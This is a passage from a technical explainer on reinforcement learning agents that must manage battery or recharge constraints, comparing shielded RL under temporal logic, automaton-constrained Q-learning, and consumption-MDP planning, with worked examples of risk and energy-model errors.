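Some recent work on learning agents uses time windows instead of an energy level. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) uses soft actor-critic to train an agent that must recharge periodically. It states this requirement in signal temporal logic, which extends LTL to real-valued signals and explicit time intervals. The agent met the requirement 99.56% of the time during training. An agent without the constraint earned more reward, as expected if charging takes time away from the task. A second test required a charger visit every 110 steps in 300-step episodes.

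The few failures were mostly late arrivals, which *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* treats as extensions of the deadline. That is reasonable only if the time window is short enough to leave some energy in reserve.

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) describes a requirement closer to the battery model. In one of its motivating examples, a warehouse robot must stay close enough to its charging station to reach it on its remaining charge. In the three rooms, this means having at least 1 unit in H and 2 in W, the levels the planning algorithm computes.

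For each action, the method learns to estimate the future task reward and the lowest value that a safety signal will take from then on. The signal is negative when the agent violates a safety condition. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose safety estimate is above a limit, normally 0. Adding up small safety penalties over a long run instead would be harder to learn and would require a limit tuned to the task.

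However, the constraint applies to the expected minimum, so it doesn't rule out failure when outcomes are random. If the minimum is 1 in 90% of runs and −1 in the rest, its expected value is 0.8. The policy satisfies the constraint even though it violates the safety condition in one run out of ten. A planner that computes the least safe level would reject this policy.

### What the model costs

The fast algorithms for consumption MDPs find a safe policy that keeps reaching its target, but they don't maximise a task reward. Blahoudek and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm even for computing the expected time to the target. To maximise average reward, a planner can include the energy level in the state and use standard methods. With 20 units of energy, the three rooms then have up to 63 combinations of room and level, and measuring energy ten times more finely gives about ten times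 as many.

The designer also has to know how much energy each action uses. For Manhattan, Blahoudek and colleagues estimated consumption from travel-time data and gave each stretch of road three possible consumption values, each with its own probability. Small errors can matter when a policy uses the whole battery. Suppose each move in the three rooms uses 1.2 units. An agent that reads its battery level correctly but plans for 1 unit per move leaves W with 2 units, needs 2.4 to get home, and runs out in the corridor.

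When consumption is uncertain, the agent can guarantee that its battery lasts only by reserving enough charge for the worst case. In the earlier example with occasional 5-unit steps, this means it usually gets home with 4 units unused.

Moves that can fail cause the same problem here as they do for a strict time limit. If each attempt to move from H to C uses one unit of charge and fails half the time, the agent can guarantee safety only by staying at the charger.

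To do any work, the agent has to accept some risk. With a battery of 20 units and 10 kept for the return through the corridor, it can work for 8 steps per trip and earn an average reward of about 0.67 while it keeps running. The battery has a 1 in 1,024 chance of running out on each trip, so the agent is eventually stranded with probability 1, after about a thousand trips on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the agent will be in service and whether someone can rescue it.
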